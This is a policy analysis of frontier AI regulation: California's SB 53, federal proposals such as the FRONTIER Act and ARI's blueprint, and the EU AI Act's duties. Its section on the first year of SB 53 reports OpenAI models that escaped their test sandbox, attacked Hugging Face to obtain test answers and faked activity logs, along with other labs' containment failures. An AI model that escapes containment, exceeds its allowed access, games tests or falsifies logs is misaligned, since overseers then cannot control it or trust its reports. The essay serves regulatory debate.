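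Bailey makes a similar case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because, like Ball, he thinks the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Some developers agree. Anthropic argues in *The need for transparency in frontier AI* that safety practices are still at an early stage, and that lying about compliance should be illegal.

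Disclosure also adds little work for companies that already publish their policies, which helps explain why both industry and safety advocates support it. Twelve companies had published theirs by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so most of the policies now public cannot be credited to SB 53.

The argument for disclosure depends on officials getting useful evidence before a serious accident. Singer, Bateman and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step, and that California will need better ways to evaluate models and learn about incidents. One of them now works at the state office that receives the incident reports, and another works at Anthropic. Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

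### Can a developer disclose that it does almost nothing?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework with hardly any safeguards, and could escape an inconvenient promise by publishing an updated policy. ARI proposes giving federal agencies the power to set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and to hold companies to them.

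ARI is right about the text of SB 53. No official has to approve a developer's reasons for changing its framework. The developer may also start selling a new model before it publishes those reasons.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that a company that admitted to doing nothing might lose business customers and would be an obvious target for legislators. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations, so a developer that published good promises but ignored them would risk being exposed by its own safety staff. Anthropic argues that the law prevents developers from "quietly" abandoning their commitments.

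This reply is fairly convincing when one company's safeguards are much worse than its rivals', but less so when all the companies weaken theirs together. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. A customer who disliked this would have had few other leading developers to choose from.

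### The first year under SB 53

An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce a developer's own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had written the disputed passage itself, and only the attorney general could ask a court to decide what it meant. OpenAI published its separate compliance framework three months later.

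A bigger test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and some faked parts of their activity logs.

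A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack clearly falls outside three of them because nobody died or was physically injured and the damage was not catastrophic. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

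OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, but faking logs was arguably a different behaviour. If so, the exclusion would not apply, although the state could still have thought the increase in risk too small. The legislature could settle the question by requiring reports whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another company's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt.

The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate, but the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. SB 53 gave them no right to ask for more. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had announced serious containment failures of their own, as LawAI (2026) noted.

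Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and his office plans to hire an AI expert and technical investigators, according to Jenner & Block's *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps*. No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December.

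The state's own figures will not provide much evidence either. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. If it reports no critical incidents for 2026, that would be weak evidence of safety, because the count would exclude the Hugging Face attack. A high total could mean either that models had become more dangerous or that developers had become more willing to report incidents.

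Supporters of disclosure can point out that the year's events led to stronger proposals, as "trust but verify" intended. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the resulting recommendations, which would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing. But much of the evidence that changed the state's position came from voluntary disclosures and journalists, and SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI not to disclose the most important incident.

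## Requiring developers to meet binding safety standards

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety promises, but no official can require stronger ones. Supporters of binding standards want the federal government to have that power. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 20 organisations urged Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory safety standards. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute. They cited the summer's containment failures and accounts from whistleblowers, and also asked for compulsory independent audits.

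### Why disclosure may not be enough

An August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, sets out how binding standards could work. Each developer would still write its own framework, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and penalise developers that fell short. The standards would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Government examiners would test models and inspect developers' practices, much as Federal Reserve staff supervise the largest banks. The rules would apply only to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed them.

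Some companies have held themselves to demanding rules, so ARI overstates a little when it argues that if companies define safety for themselves, "there are no standards". But Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because competitors had made no such promise, and a disclosure law would only have required it to explain the change. A rule that bound every large American developer would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, although it would not bind developers in China.

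The government is also already restricting models. Officials held up both Fable and GPT-5.6 without having published any criteria for release, so a binding standard might leave developers guessing less.

### The EU's binding duties and its optional code

The EU has had binding safety duties for frontier developers since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold, carries this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Article 53 adds documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models more widely.

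The Act doesn't specify what counts as adequate. A developer can show that it complies in one of four ways:

- It can follow a harmonised standard, once one exists. Article 40 then presumes that the developer meets whichever duties the standard covers.
- It can follow common specifications, which Article 41 lets the Commission write if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate. These carry the same presumption.
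- It can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard is published.
- It can use other adequate means, which the Commission will assess.

Under Articles 53 and 55, following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, but following the Code does not, although commentators often say it does. Suppose hackers steal a model from a developer that followed all the Code's security measures. If those measures were a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to start by presuming that the developer's security was adequate. Because they are only part of the Code, the Commission could weigh the evidence without that presumption and find a breach, although Article 101 requires it to take commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

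Article 56 also lets the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act does not define the phrase. Developers could still comply by other means, so approval would probably raise the Code's standing without making it compulsory. The Commission judged the Code adequate in August 2025, but only in an opinion, which is a weaker step than the implementing act that Article 56 requires for general validity.

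OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the Code. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on documentation and copyright. Developers that don't sign are still bound by the Act. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

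Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand information, evaluate models and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

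The Code leaves developers a good deal of discretion. A signatory must assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and set its own criteria for deciding whether each is acceptable. The Commission can challenge those criteria, so how much discretion developers have in practice will depend on how often it does.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

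The most developed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July.

The bill's main duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years. A large developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

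| | Safety framework | Independent verification | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Large developers | Very large developers | Any frontier developer |
| Who sets the standard | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements within 180 days | Verifiers propose methods and the Under Secretary approves them | The Secretary of Commerce decides whether a catastrophic risk is imminent |
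| Who checks | An outside auditor, every year | A licensed verifier, at least every six months | The Secretary, with later review by a court |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, but only for breaches such as refusing access | Up to $10 million per violation per day, or prison for wilful violations |
| When it starts | One year after enactment | One year after the first suitable verifier gets a licence | On enactment |

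The verifiers would be independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the government to assess whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, they would have to judge the framework itself.

The test is whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose one verifier expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and sees a 10% chance that it will contribute to a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, which is an odd result for a safety standard given such a high chance of disaster. A second verifier who puts the chance at 30% would expect a loss of $150 billion and fail the model. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to say which verifier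 is right.

### Is the FRONTIER Act's standard binding?

The July text would require developers to have, publish and follow a framework. It is less clear whether it would require them to meet an adequate level of safety.

In its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that frameworks must conform to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. Section 3 of the bill tells the Under Secretary to issue those requirements. But section 4, which contains the duty to have a framework and the penalty for breaching it, never mentions the requirements. A court would probably read the two sections together, because the requirements would otherwise have little purpose. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to section 4.

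The rules on verification have a bigger gap, because the bill lists no penalty for a developer that receives a bad assessment and doesn't fix the problem. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or intended to do about the assessment. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether this was enough, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the assessment. Officials could intervene if the risk was both catastrophic and imminent, but otherwise a developer with inadequate safeguards would mainly face bad publicity.

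Accounts differ on whether Trahan's revised bill still sets binding standards. Targeted News Service reported that she released a summary on 19 November and said the bill text would follow. The summary can't settle the question, because the July summary was more definite about the minimum requirements than the July bill was. The answer will depend on whether the new text penalises developers whose frameworks fall below the minimum, and whether it requires developers to fix the problems that verifiers find.

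A rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is at an earlier stage. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on the same day. It is also a bipartisan House bill. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would create federal safety requirements, with outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger rules. The sponsors were still taking advice on the text, and their announcement did not give a starting date or name the agency that would write the requirements.

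### Can anyone measure whether a model is safe enough?

Critics of binding standards argue that the science is too immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist".

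Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act agree that the science of testing is immature. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers precisely because "the tests don't exist yet". Small groups such as METR and Apollo Research do the best independent work, with whatever access they can negotiate. A legal requirement would guarantee these groups access and paying customers, so the tests might improve faster.

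That is a good reason to require access for verifiers, but a weaker reason to rely on their verdicts straight away. Immature measurement is also a much bigger problem for some standards than for others. Auditors already know how to check whether a company controls access to its model weights, and an official can easily tell whether it reported an incident within 72 hours. The difficulty of measurement is therefore a strong objection to a legal pass mark for catastrophic risk, but a poor one to minimum rules on security, incident reporting and access for outside testers.

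### How quickly would the rules go out of date?

Europe's experience with AI standards supports the critics. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems, largely because the standards weren't ready. The 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models, and the EU does not appear to have listed any harmonised standard for them in its Official Journal.

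The Code of Practice was written much faster. Independent experts began work on it in autumn 2024, with comments from hundreds of organisations, and published it in July 2025, only ten weeks past their deadline. They didn't need the consensus of a standards committee, which probably explains much of the difference in speed. Frontier safety rules can evidently be written in under a year, though the Code is less precise than a technical standard and carries less legal weight.

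Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the FRONTIER Act, answers that the bill licenses verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Fathom, another supporter, which promotes independent verification, adds that verifiers could improve their methods over time and that the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. The bill would also require the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements every year.

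This would keep the statute from going out of date but make the standard harder to predict, because two verifiers could use different methods and disagree about the same developer. ARI would keep the regulator in charge of the standards and never let the required level of safety fall from one review to the next. That might make officials reluctant to drop a test that turned out to be useless, in case critics accused them of lowering the minimum.

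### Would the largest developers control the system?

The FRONTIER Act would put little burden on smaller rivals, because a start-up would spend far less than $10 billion. But the largest developers could influence what the rules say. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's version applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would in effect let only the Commerce Department stop a model. The FRONTIER Act has very similar terms, possibly because they are sensible or because California had already used the same figures, so the similarity is not strong evidence of regulatory capture.

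The verifiers are a more likely weak point because each developer would choose its own, as under Ball's plan. The July bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry and to disclose their funding. But it would protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A careless verifier could lose its licence but would not have to compensate victims.

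ARI proposes paying verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, limiting how much of their income can come from one developer, and eventually having the government assign a second verifier to each risk. It opposes legal immunity for verifiers once officials rely on their work. These safeguards seem well worth adding because a verifier that needs a developer's business next year has a reason to be lenient.

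### Could the government run it?

The July bill assigns a lot of work to an office that it hardly describes. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the only basis for the Under Secretary's position is a single line in the definitions. The bill authorises no budget for the office, and its only fees cover the cost of registering developers. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to finish three sets of regulations, after public comment. By comparison, PHMSA took more than three years to adopt one new edition of an existing fire code.

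Verification would start slowly even if it stayed on schedule. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. If the first verifier got its licence at the end of that year, the largest developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive until mid-2029.

ARI doubts that a healthy market for verifiers exists today, so it would have government staff do all the examinations at first. The government wouldn't have to wait for the market to develop, but it would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire. ARI suggests using the special pay rules of a national laboratory. Without those rules or a similar measure, its plan would probably face the same shortage of experts.

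Emergency powers need capable staff too. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises recent proposals for assuming that someone will recognise an imminent catastrophe. The July bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which gives officials little help in recognising it. On a preliminary finding, they could order restrictions on a model for up to 45 days. Until the Secretary issued a final order, the developer could challenge the preliminary one in court only on constitutional grounds. Under ARI's version, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

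### What happens to state laws?

Many developers and members of Congress want a single federal standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. The patchwork is a modest burden so far, because a developer could meet most of the requirements in California, New York and Illinois by following the strictest version of each. The case for a federal standard will become stronger if more states pass laws, or if California adopts baseline standards that differ from those elsewhere.

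The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for independent auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says this restriction is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, drew immediate opposition in June over its preemption of state laws (Roll Call, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought preemption would make it harmful overall. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, warns that the July bill could displace state laws and then fail in court. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation,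 criticises the July version for dropping the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. California's protections would probably survive, because the preemption clause doesn't mention whistleblowers, but they would not help employees in most other states.

ARI would instead let compliance with a federal rule satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. SB 53 already takes roughly this approach to federal guidance on incident reporting. Developers would avoid duplicate paperwork, and states could still set higher standards. Developers would not get the single national rule that many of them want, but Congress could show that its own protections worked before removing existing ones.

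The July bill's preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would apply on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If courts read the clause as the sponsors do, SB 53's framework rules would lapse up to a year before the federal ones began. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties start. It has time to do so, since Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor.
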